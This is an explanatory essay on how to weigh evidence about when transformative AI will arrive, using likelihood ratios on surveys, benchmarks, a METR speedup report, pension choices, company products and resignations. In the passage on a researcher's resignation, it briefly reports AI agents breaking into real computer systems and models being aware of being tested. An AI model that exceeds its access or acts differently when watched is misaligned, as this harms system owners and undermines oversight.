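# Which evidence bears on whether transformative AI is near, and how to weigh it

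## What "near" means and how evidence should move a forecast

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Most debates about them centre on transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, company founders, economists and hobby forecasters have disagreed for decades about when it will arrive. They use very different kinds of evidence, including computing power, test scores, company revenue, interest rates, expert surveys and whether people in the industry have stopped saving for a pension. Some of this evidence should change a forecast a lot, but much of it should hardly change it at all. Forecasters need a clearly stated milestone and a little probability theory to tell the difference.

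### Which milestone?

Two forecasts of when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work) will arrive can be decades apart without disagreeing, if the forecasters have different machines in mind. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, Anthony (2020) asked members of Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, for a date. At the end of October 2025, their combined estimate was October 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert named 2050, but for a different machine.

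Anna's machine is fairly modest. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an older version of the same question from when it still used the phrase AGI, has four requirements:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score 90% or more on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
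- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in the training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play

One unified system has to do all of it. The question's own text adds that a typical college-educated person could do all four easily.

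Ben's definition, from the Forecasting Research Institute, requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system could meet all of Anna's criteria and still fail Ben's because it was useless as an accountant.

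Wording matters even on one platform. When Anthony's question stood at October 2027, the Metaculus question about a "general AI system", without the "weakly", stood at June 2033. The definitions also don't run in order from easy to hard. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the stricter Metaculus definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so it may be harder to meet than "AI that can do remote jobs". But the same definition doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 69 years later, in 2116,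 although a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job.

For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has mostly stopped using the term AGI and uses narrower milestones instead. Three of them come up often in the current debate.

An automated coder is an AI system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a present-day project with the system and no human coders would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The system may use 5% of the project's computing power.

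A superhuman AI researcher does the same for research as a whole, including "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this in plain terms as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

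A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation.

Even a single forecaster can give these milestones different dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much, while their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. None of this is yet transformative AI, because a superhuman AI researcher could be running in a data centre while farms, hospitals and building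 sites carry on as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes the time until a system has a given capability, the time until it has a given effect in the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. An argument for one of these dates doesn't by itself support another.

Company statements also need to be made specific before they are judged. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first spells out what that would mean in practice, then explains why its author doubts it.

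### A timeline is a spread of dates

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives, so a single year summarizes it poorly. The spread is often more informative than the middle. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert medians are a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

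Multiplying through to account for the "if" gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because medians of different answers do not strictly multiply. They imply that these experts think AGI becomes as likely as not somewhere in the later 2050s, rather than by 2050. The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" also omits the one-in-five chance that it comes by 2039, which is soon enough to matter for a pension, a degree or a power station.

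### Odds and likelihood ratios

Evidence moves a forecast by a simple rule, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then:

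new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster might give the claim "transformative AI arrives by 2035" a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4, perhaps from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. A finding that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A finding only 1.1 times as likely raises the odds to 1.1:4, and the probability stays under 22%. A finding that is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false lowers the forecast.

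| Starting probability | Ratio 1/3 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 21.6% | 42.9% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 52.4% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

The same arithmetic works on a whole timeline. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on a milestone before 2030, 40% on 2030 to 2050, and 40% on later or never. She then sees evidence that had a 60% chance of appearing in the first case, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. Multiplying each forecast probability by the chance of the evidence in that case, then rescaling so the results sum to 100%, gives about 33%, 44% and 22%.

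A weak argument is one whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, and its conclusion may still be true. Suppose someone believes that AGI will come in 2030 because of a dream. Showing that the dream is worthless as evidence should return a listener to the probability she held before she heard about it, and no lower. People make the mistake of refuting a bad argument for short timelines and concluding that timelines are long, or the reverse.

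Weak evidence can also add up. Ten findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 2.6, enough to raise a probability from 20% to 39%. This calculation only works if the findings are independent.

### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Nobody can measure most of these ratios, but four questions help estimate them. The questions apply equally to evidence for short and long timelines.

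- Would we see this if the claim were false?
- Does it concern the milestone in dispute?
- Is it already counted in other evidence?
- Could somebody have selected or staged it?

**Would we see this if the claim were false?** The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false, and people often skip the second half. For example, a new AI model beating the last one on a set of tests fits a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 and one in which it arrives in 2080 equally well, because new models nearly always beat old ones. If the improvement is unusually large, though, its size is evidence.

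**Does the evidence concern the milestone in dispute?** Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, lean towards clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers right or wrong. Real work is messier. If he is right, a high score is good evidence that a model can do clear-cut tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a research department.

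Strong evidence that AI will automate coding can be much weaker evidence that transformative AI is near, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AI automates coding by 2030 as it is otherwise. Suppose also that coding is automated by then in 90% of the worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2035, and in 40% of the worlds where it doesn't. If the finding bears on transformative AI only through coding, its likelihood ratio for transformative AI is about 2. Even proof that coding will be automated by 2030 would have a ratio of only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so better evidence about coding can't raise the ratio above that. A higher ratio would require an argument that the two milestones are more closely linked.

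**Is it already counted in other evidence?** Suppose a forecaster starts at odds of 1 to 4 and comes across the same ratio-3 finding in the original report, in a news story and from an expert who has read the report. Accidentally counting it three times raises the odds to 27 to 4, or 87%. All three sources rest on one finding, so it should count once, which gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%.

Readers could easily have made this mistake in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Over the next few days, a reader could have seen alarming forecasts from several people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with quotations from Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who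 works at METR. But Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, name the METR report as the biggest single source of their update, and Zvi describes their new forecast and Christiano's as the two prominent reactions to it. The reactions are some additional evidence, since these people might have read the report and found it unconvincing, but they are far from being separate findings.

The evidence within a single forecast can overlap too. Lifland and colleagues list five simple extrapolations alongside a version of their own larger model, and most of the results fall in 2027. Two of the extrapolations use self-reported figures for how much AI adds to researchers' output, and another is a simplified form of the larger model. When two pieces of evidence overlap only in part, the ratio for the later one should compare how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim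 is false, taking the earlier one as known in both cases.

**Could somebody have selected or staged it?** The earlier ratio of 3 could come from a test that gives a striking result 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Now suppose a company runs ten independent tests like this and publishes the best one. At least one striking result is practically certain if the claim is true, and 89% likely if it is false. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.12, even though nobody lied and the published result is real. Staging weakens the evidence further, because someone who can produce the sign at will can do so whether or not the claim is true.

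The METR report is harder to weigh. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. A company would want to protect trade secrets whether or not AI was doubling its pace, so the redaction is almost no evidence either way. But it leaves outsiders with less information than METR's staff had. They have to rely on the judgement of METR, which relies on Anthropic for access. The ratio should therefore be smaller for an outside reader than for the people who saw the data. Cotra herself agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, of better quality.

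### Evidence that everyone expected

If a forecaster was sure that something would happen, she expected it whether her claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing it should not change her forecast. If she was less than sure, the claim's new probability can be at most its old probability divided by the probability she gave to seeing that evidence. For example, a forecaster who gives a claim a 20% chance and thinks a result 95% likely cannot reasonably go above 21.1% when the result comes in.

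The absence of an expected result can change a forecast much more than its appearance. Suppose a result has a 97% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 95% chance if it is false. Seeing the result raises a 20% forecast to 20.3%, while not seeing it lowers the forecast to 13%. The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is zero, so a person who can already tell which way next month's news will move her forecast should move it now.

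Zvi makes this complaint about the response to METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He made only minor updates and thinks anyone who made a major one had previously made a mistake. Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, and people inside the companies had been saying as much in public.

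I think the rule supports half of what he claims. Surprise alone does not prove a mistake. Lifland and colleagues read the METR report as implying that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their modelled forecasts had given a speedup that large by November a probability of under 4%. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen one time in 25, and the forecaster should revise the forecast a lot when one does. The earlier forecast was a mistake only if the public evidence at the time should already have raised that probability, and the Opus 5.5 estimate is a fair reason to think it should have.

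A surprising measurement may also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time if the large speedup were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who initially gave the large speedup a 4% chance should then raise that to about 23%, a big increase that still leaves her well short of believing it. To become more confident, she would need either a higher starting probability or a more reliable measurement.

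## Personal choices and company conduct as evidence

In October 2026 Nate Soares told The Atlantic that he does not save for retirement. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He still has a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, from a job at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for a decade. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, he doesn't save because he thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within ten years.

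Soares has backed his opinion with his own money, but his pension choice is evidence about how close powerful AI is only if the choice reveals what he believes and his belief depends on how close AI really is. Both links are imperfect, and the second is much weaker than the first.

### What an unpaid pension reveals

People skip saving for retirement for contradictory reasons. Soares thinks nobody will be alive to spend the money. Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that nobody should worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years' time. According to Fortune (2026), he expects AI and robotics to end scarcity, so that nobody will need the savings.

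Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason in 2023. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, he said he wasn't paying into his 401(k) because he wanted money he could access in a disaster. He was talking about catastrophic risks "on a longer time horizon", so he could have made the same choice without expecting transformative AI soon.

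The same programme interviewed Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI. They had not opened a college savings plan for their children, then aged 8 and 6, and were taking an expensive extra holiday instead. This choice does imply a rough date, since the children would reach college age around 2033 and 2035. But Marketplace also pointed out that a person who expects mass unemployment might instead save as much as possible.

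A pension decision also depends on both when someone expects AI to arrive and how well they expect it to go. Suppose two people give superintelligent AI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. One thinks it would have a 70% chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks 10%. They would then put the chance of extinction within the decade at 56% and 8%, and only the first has much reason to give up on a pension.

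More gets lost when other people retell the story. Tangermann's August 2025 summary of an Atlantic article, Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), appeared under the title *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* and said that Hendrycks expects humanity to be gone by the time he retires. That is a much stronger claim than wanting accessible savings. Hendrycks may have changed his mind in two years, or the retelling may have made his claim stronger, and someone who saw only the headline couldn't know which.

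### From the belief to the fact

Soares made his choice long before today's AI systems existed. A decade before October 2026 is 2016, about six years before ChatGPT. He had left Google for MIRI even earlier, in 2014, according to NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Whatever persuaded him to stop saving, it wasn't the performance of any current model. (Americans generally can't pay into a former employer's 401(k) anyway, so that account would have stood still whatever he believed. But he also says he isn't saving for retirement elsewhere.)

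He could have started again if later events had reassured him, so the fact that he hasn't is slight evidence, but only that he is still worried. We can learn that more precisely from his stated forecast.

An example with invented numbers shows why a researcher's decision to stop saving for retirement is weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. Suppose 12% of AI researchers would strongly believe that it will arrive by then if this were true, and 10% would if it were false. These figures are close because many people formed the belief from general arguments, years before anyone could check it. Suppose also that 30% of believers stop saving for retirement, along with 3% of everyone else.

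- If the claim is true, the share of researchers who don't save is 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.03 = 6.24%.
- If it is false, the share is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 5.7%.

The likelihood ratio is 6.24/5.7, or about 1.09. It would move a 20% forecast to 21.5%.

In this example, a researcher's decision to stop saving for a pension is strong evidence of belief. Believers are ten times as likely as other researchers to stop, so learning that she has stopped raises the probability that she is a believer from about 10% to more than half. But her belief is only weak evidence that transformative AI is near, with a likelihood ratio of 12/10, or 1.2. Even knowing for certain that she is a believer would not raise the ratio above 1.2, so a more dramatic sacrifice could not either.

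Someone who thinks the pension decision is stronger evidence has to argue that researchers' beliefs depend more on whether the claim is true than assumed here. If 30% of researchers would believe the claim when it was true and 10% when it was false, the same decision would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The disagreement is then about how well researchers forecast AI, which their pension decisions can't settle.

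A person's or company's conduct adds new evidence only when it reflects information that the reader doesn't have. In early 2024, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum regretted every dollar in their "super", the Australian pension, mainly because Google had released its Gemini 1.5 model. Anybody could look at Gemini 1.5, so the commenter's regret adds little to what readers could learn from the model itself.

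### Why the newsworthy case is weaker still

The ratio of 1.09 applies to a researcher picked at random, which Soares was not. Suppose a reporter can reach 100 researchers and needs one who has stopped saving. With the same invented numbers, and treating the researchers as independent, she finds at least one 99.8% of the time if the claim is true and 99.7% of the time if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.001. Her article would be accurate but would provide almost no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

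Counting all the non-savers would be fairer but wouldn't help much. A survey of 1,000 researchers would find about 62 non-savers if the claim were true and 57 if it were false, and chance alone would typically move the count by about seven either way.

The forum essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, by the user tobyj, shows how selection favours unusual stories, since nobody would write an essay about colleagues with normal pensions. The title comes from a conversation at a London party in 2022, where an AI alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension. The author warns that he is writing from memory, which he calls "so so". As the story passed from the colleagues to the researcher to the author, "no more than the minimum" became "no one puts money in". Several readers replied that they do pay into their pensions.

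Repeated coverage can also make one decision look like more evidence than it is. Soares' pension was news in August 2025 and again in October 2026, when the later interview produced separate stories in several outlets. All of this coverage concerns a decision he made around 2016. He left Google twelve years ago, but NDTV's headline calls him an ex-Google engineer, which could suggest that he saw something alarming there.

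### How people with the same forecast can save differently

Some people who believe transformative AI is near still save, and the arithmetic of pensions explains why. A saver might, for example, earn 5% a year after inflation but think there is a 50% chance that money will be useless in ten years.

| $100 of the saver's own money, after ten years | Average value | Equivalent yearly return |
|---|---|---|
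| No risk of useless money | $163 | 5% |
| 50% chance that money is useless | $81 | −2% |
| 50% chance that money is useless, with a 100% employer match | $163 | 5% |

Halving the expected value over ten years costs about 7 percentage points of return a year, a loss large enough that it could reasonably put someone off saving on its own. But many American employers match some of what a worker pays in. A 100% match doubles the money on the first day and exactly cancels the 50% risk. Two people with the same forecast can reasonably make opposite choices about saving because one has a more generous match. Matches usually stop at some share of salary, so the same person might pay in up to that limit and no further.

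The time to retirement also matters. If the 50% risk falls entirely within the next ten years, a worker who will retire in thirty loses only a little over 2 points a year, because the risk is spread over three times as long. If the risk continues at 50% per decade, she still loses 7 points a year.

Average returns also don't reflect that a pension is worth most if AI disappoints and the saver grows old in the usual way. jefftk (2024) argues in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* that Americans who expect enormous changes should often use retirement accounts anyway, because the chance of needing the money is still large enough to plan for. He also thinks the money is easier to withdraw than people assume. A saver can usually move a Roth 401k, which holds contributions from taxed income, into another account and withdraw those contributions without tax or penalty. Retirement accounts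 also have some protection in bankruptcy. His advice depends on American rules and doesn't suit someone who needs the money soon, but it weakens Hendrycks' reason for staying out.

### The same argument in reverse

People also use conduct to argue that transformative AI is far off. In 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company expecting to run large parts of the economy soon "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads" against silly videos. He concluded that OpenAI had hoped for the most consequential invention in modern history and then realized that its technology wasn't powerful enough to transform the world on its own.

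This argument has some merit. Engineers and chips used for a video app aren't available for research, and they would be most valuable to a company that thought it was two years from AGI. A LessWrong user made the same point in *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?* (Atlas is OpenAI's web browser). Some commenters agreed that progress was stalling. Others suggested that the products would make money, that a browser would provide training data for AI agents, that OpenAI wanted to become an "everything app", or that it was hedging in case AGI took decades. Most of these motives make sense whether AGI is near or far.

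The need for money may even be greater if AGI is near, because the computing power has to be paid for sooner. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the company by saying that it needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort was going into AGI. After OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put adverts in ChatGPT, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that it needed a strong business model to bring AI to people who can't pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). Both executives had reason to say this whatever they believed, so their statements are weak evidence of their beliefs. But a company short of cash would sell adverts whether or not it believed AGI was near, which weakens Newport's inference.

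Comparing companies further weakens the inference from advertising to AGI timelines. That same month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he was surprised that OpenAI had moved so fast on adverts. Yet Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reported that he expected AGI in 5 to 10 years, later than his peers at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom said it could come as early as 2026 or 2027. If restraint about advertising showed confidence that AGI was near, his forecast should have been earlier than OpenAI's.

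*AI plot twist* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported OpenAI's closure of Sora in March, only months after the launch. Both events probably had little to do with AGI. If launching the app showed that OpenAI had stopped believing in AGI, closing it should show that the belief had returned, which seems less likely. Newport himself had doubted that the app would last, because the videos were so expensive to make.

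His argument, like the one about Soares' pension, has to infer what people expect from what they do, and then whether AGI is near from what they expect. Suppose a company would launch such an app 70% of the time if its leaders expected AGI soon, and 90% of the time if they didn't. Suppose also that the leaders would expect AGI soon 60% of the time if it were near, and 50% of the time if it weren't. The launch then has a likelihood ratio of 0.975, which lowers a 20% forecast to 19.6%. These numbers are also invented, but the launch would still be weak evidence if the gap between 70% and 90% were twice as large.

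Family and housing decisions are weaker evidence still. AI researchers who have children or buy houses may still believe in short timelines. A house is somewhere to live this year, and land would stay scarce even if AI made most goods cheap. People have children even in wartime. Being childless doesn't prove much either, since someone who expects AI to improve fertility medicine might put off having children for that reason. If 50% of researchers who don't believe in short timelines have children, and 45% of those who do, then with the earlier figures for belief, learning that a researcher is a parent has a likelihood ratio of about 0.998.

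Junior hiring is a similar case. A company may want junior staff for the work it has now, and it can stop hiring or lay people off later. Hiring would be stronger evidence if the company gave juniors expensive ten-year guarantees.

Musk's case shows how easily people could cite conduct selectively. According to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*, he had recently gone to court over a $139 billion pay package. His company SpaceX's stock market debut made him the first trillionaire in June 2026, and Rogelberg (2026) noted that Musk had spent the run-up saying that money would one day not matter. Anyone who counts Soares' empty pension as evidence for short timelines should count Musk's lawsuit as evidence against them. But the lawsuit deserves about as little weight as the pension, because Musk may want shares for the control they bring, and he might want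 a fortune in the meantime whatever he expects in twenty years.

### What a resignation adds

Conduct has one advantage over talk, which is that it can cost money. A person who gives up money for a belief probably holds it. If that person works inside an AI company, they may know things that outsiders don't, so the belief may be better informed than most.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is a good test. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He left after four months, and his shares would have started to vest (become his) after six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him saying that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and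 had presumably received their shares.

This makes it hard to claim that Coxon was promoting his employer, since someone trying to talk up Anthropic's shares would have waited two months. The sacrifice also helps distinguish a sincere believer from a fraud, because the believer doubts that the company's future will go well, values the shares less, and so gives up less. The test is imperfect because he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

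But sincerity was only one of the doubts about his warning, and a fairly small one. Suppose a reader was 80% sure that Coxon meant what he wrote, and the resignation made her 98% sure. Suppose also that a sincere insider would give such a warning 30% of the time if transformative AI were coming by 2035 and 20% of the time if it weren't, while an insincere one would give it 25% of the time in both cases. The resignation then raises the warning's likelihood ratio from 1.38 to 1.49. If her forecast started at 20%, the warning would raise it to 26% without the resignation and 27% with it. Most of the increase comes from the warning itself, and only because the example assumes that insiders know something about whether transformative AI is near.

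His stated reasons were the race between companies, the difficulty of monitoring new models, the models' awareness of being tested, and recent incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. The companies had already disclosed the break-ins. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what competitive pressure would do in future. He cited no undisclosed measurement of how close superintelligence is.

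International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he had heard colleagues say "endgame" and "crunch time", and that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. This is useful evidence about what insiders believe, but colleagues who use the same phrases can't be treated as independent witnesses. Many of them may have separately looked at strong evidence, or people who were already worried may have chosen to work at Anthropic and then talked to each other every day.

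Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. He also said that current models were not an extinction threat. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic even though his fears were similar to those of Coxon, who resigned. Someone who thinks the danger is real can leave in protest or stay to work on it, so neither choice is strong evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

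Reporters also singled out Coxon. His post had over 115 million views by the time Mills interviewed him, while employees who stayed that Tuesday gave reporters nothing to cover. The coverage was also sometimes careless about what he had seen. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at "the lab", although he spent most of that time at OpenAI.

Newport accepts that the Anthropic employees who spoke out believe what they say about superintelligent AI, but denies that they are right. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build such machines, and that simply scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He may be wrong about the technology, but a resignation can't show that, no matter how much money Coxon gave up.

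Insiders' conduct would be stronger evidence if it followed information that outsiders lacked. Suppose a third of one research team resigned in the weeks after an internal test, while similar teams at other companies stayed, and those who left had earlier been sceptical of short timelines. Ordinary worry about AI would not easily explain that timing. A company that paused its own training after such a test would be giving up far more than a pension contribution, though it might be reacting to a security failure rather than to signs that transformative AI was near. In either case, an outsider would want to know what the test had found.

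## Past mistakes, single failures and single successes

Many popular arguments about timelines rely on things anyone can point out: earlier predictions of AGI failed, exponential growth always slows down, a chatbot made an absurd mistake, or an AI system has just proved a famous theorem. The first three would be true in almost any year, whether AGI was five years away or fifty. The fourth is new and deserves more attention.

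### "AGI has always been twenty years away"

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and recent predictions were similar to old ones that had already failed.

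The strongest version of this argument is about method. If forecasters were tracking real progress, their predicted time to AGI should shrink as the years pass. If it stays at about twenty years, that suggests people like the number, perhaps because it is close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check. If 35% of forecasters would name a date about twenty years off however close AGI was, such a forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1.

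But their failure isn't evidence that AGI is far away. Simon's prediction for 1985 would have failed whether AGI were coming in 2030 or 2130. Even taken together, the failed predictions show only that AGI hasn't arrived yet, which we knew. Some predictions in the dataset haven't even failed, since a 2012 prediction of "15 to 25 years" covers 2027 to 2037. The dataset may also exaggerate how optimistic researchers were, because people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to publish a date.

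Forecasters have also been too cautious. The mathematician Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof came in November 2026, 24 years earlier. This one error doesn't show that the next cautious forecast will be as far off. Past errors would be stronger evidence against either camp if its current forecasters used the same methods as those who were wrong, and if their dates kept shifting in the same direction.

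### What seventy years without AGI are worth

A long record of failure does carry some information, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, found a simple way to extract it. If something could have happened in each of the last n years but never did, his rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening next year. The chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is then:

m / (n + m + 1)

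AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 years without AGI, so the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. A forecaster could instead date serious work from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of research. That leaves only 14 years without AGI and more than triples the chance, to 10/25, or 40%.

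The rule also makes early success implausibly likely. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. If applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving by 1966.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced that assumption in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He estimated the chance of success in the first year from comparisons such as other ambitious goals of research fields and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. His central figure was 1 in 300, and he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. If the first-year chance is 1/k, Laplace's formula becomes m/(k − 1 + n + m).

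| First-year chance | AGI within ten years, clock starts 1956 | Clock starts 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 40.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With Davidson's assumption of a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, the start date hardly matters any more, because the assumption has the same effect as 299 earlier years of failure, and adding 14 or 70 to that makes little difference. The record since 1956 also favours his assumption. The probability of seventy years without success is 81% under Davidson's assumption and 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's version, a likelihood ratio of about 58.

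Calendar years are still a poor measure of effort, since AI research uses far more people and computing power now than in 1970. Davidson therefore tried defining an attempt in other ways, such as a 1% increase in the total research done so far. If that total doubles over the next decade, the decade contains about 70 attempts instead of ten. Combining the different definitions, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

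These priors are only "semi-informative" because, by design, they exclude evidence about how good AI systems are. In 2021, 8% was a reasonable starting point, to be updated with that evidence. Anyone who quotes it today as a finished forecast has skipped the update.

### "Exponentials always flatten"

The trends behind short timelines will have to slow down eventually, because nothing physical can keep doubling forever. That counts against short timelines only if the slowdown comes before transformative AI does.

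People can be right that a trend will slow without knowing how much growth remains, as computer chips show. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. A prediction in 1965 that the trend would slow would have proved right within a decade, yet the number of components on a chip has since grown more than a million-fold.

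A curve also gives little warning of its own ceiling. In the standard S-shaped model, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)

At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% lower than at the start. At 10%, it is only 10% lower, which is hard to spot in noisy data, even though there is room for just over three more doublings. So a steady trend is consistent with a ceiling either three or thirty doublings away.

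Evidence about a particular limit would be much more useful. It would have to show what is running out (such as chips, electricity, data or money), include an estimate of how much is left, and show that the milestone needs more than that. Suppose a careful study found such a limit, and that this finding was 40% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2035 and 80% likely if it wasn't. The ratio of 0.5 would lower a 20% forecast to about 11%.

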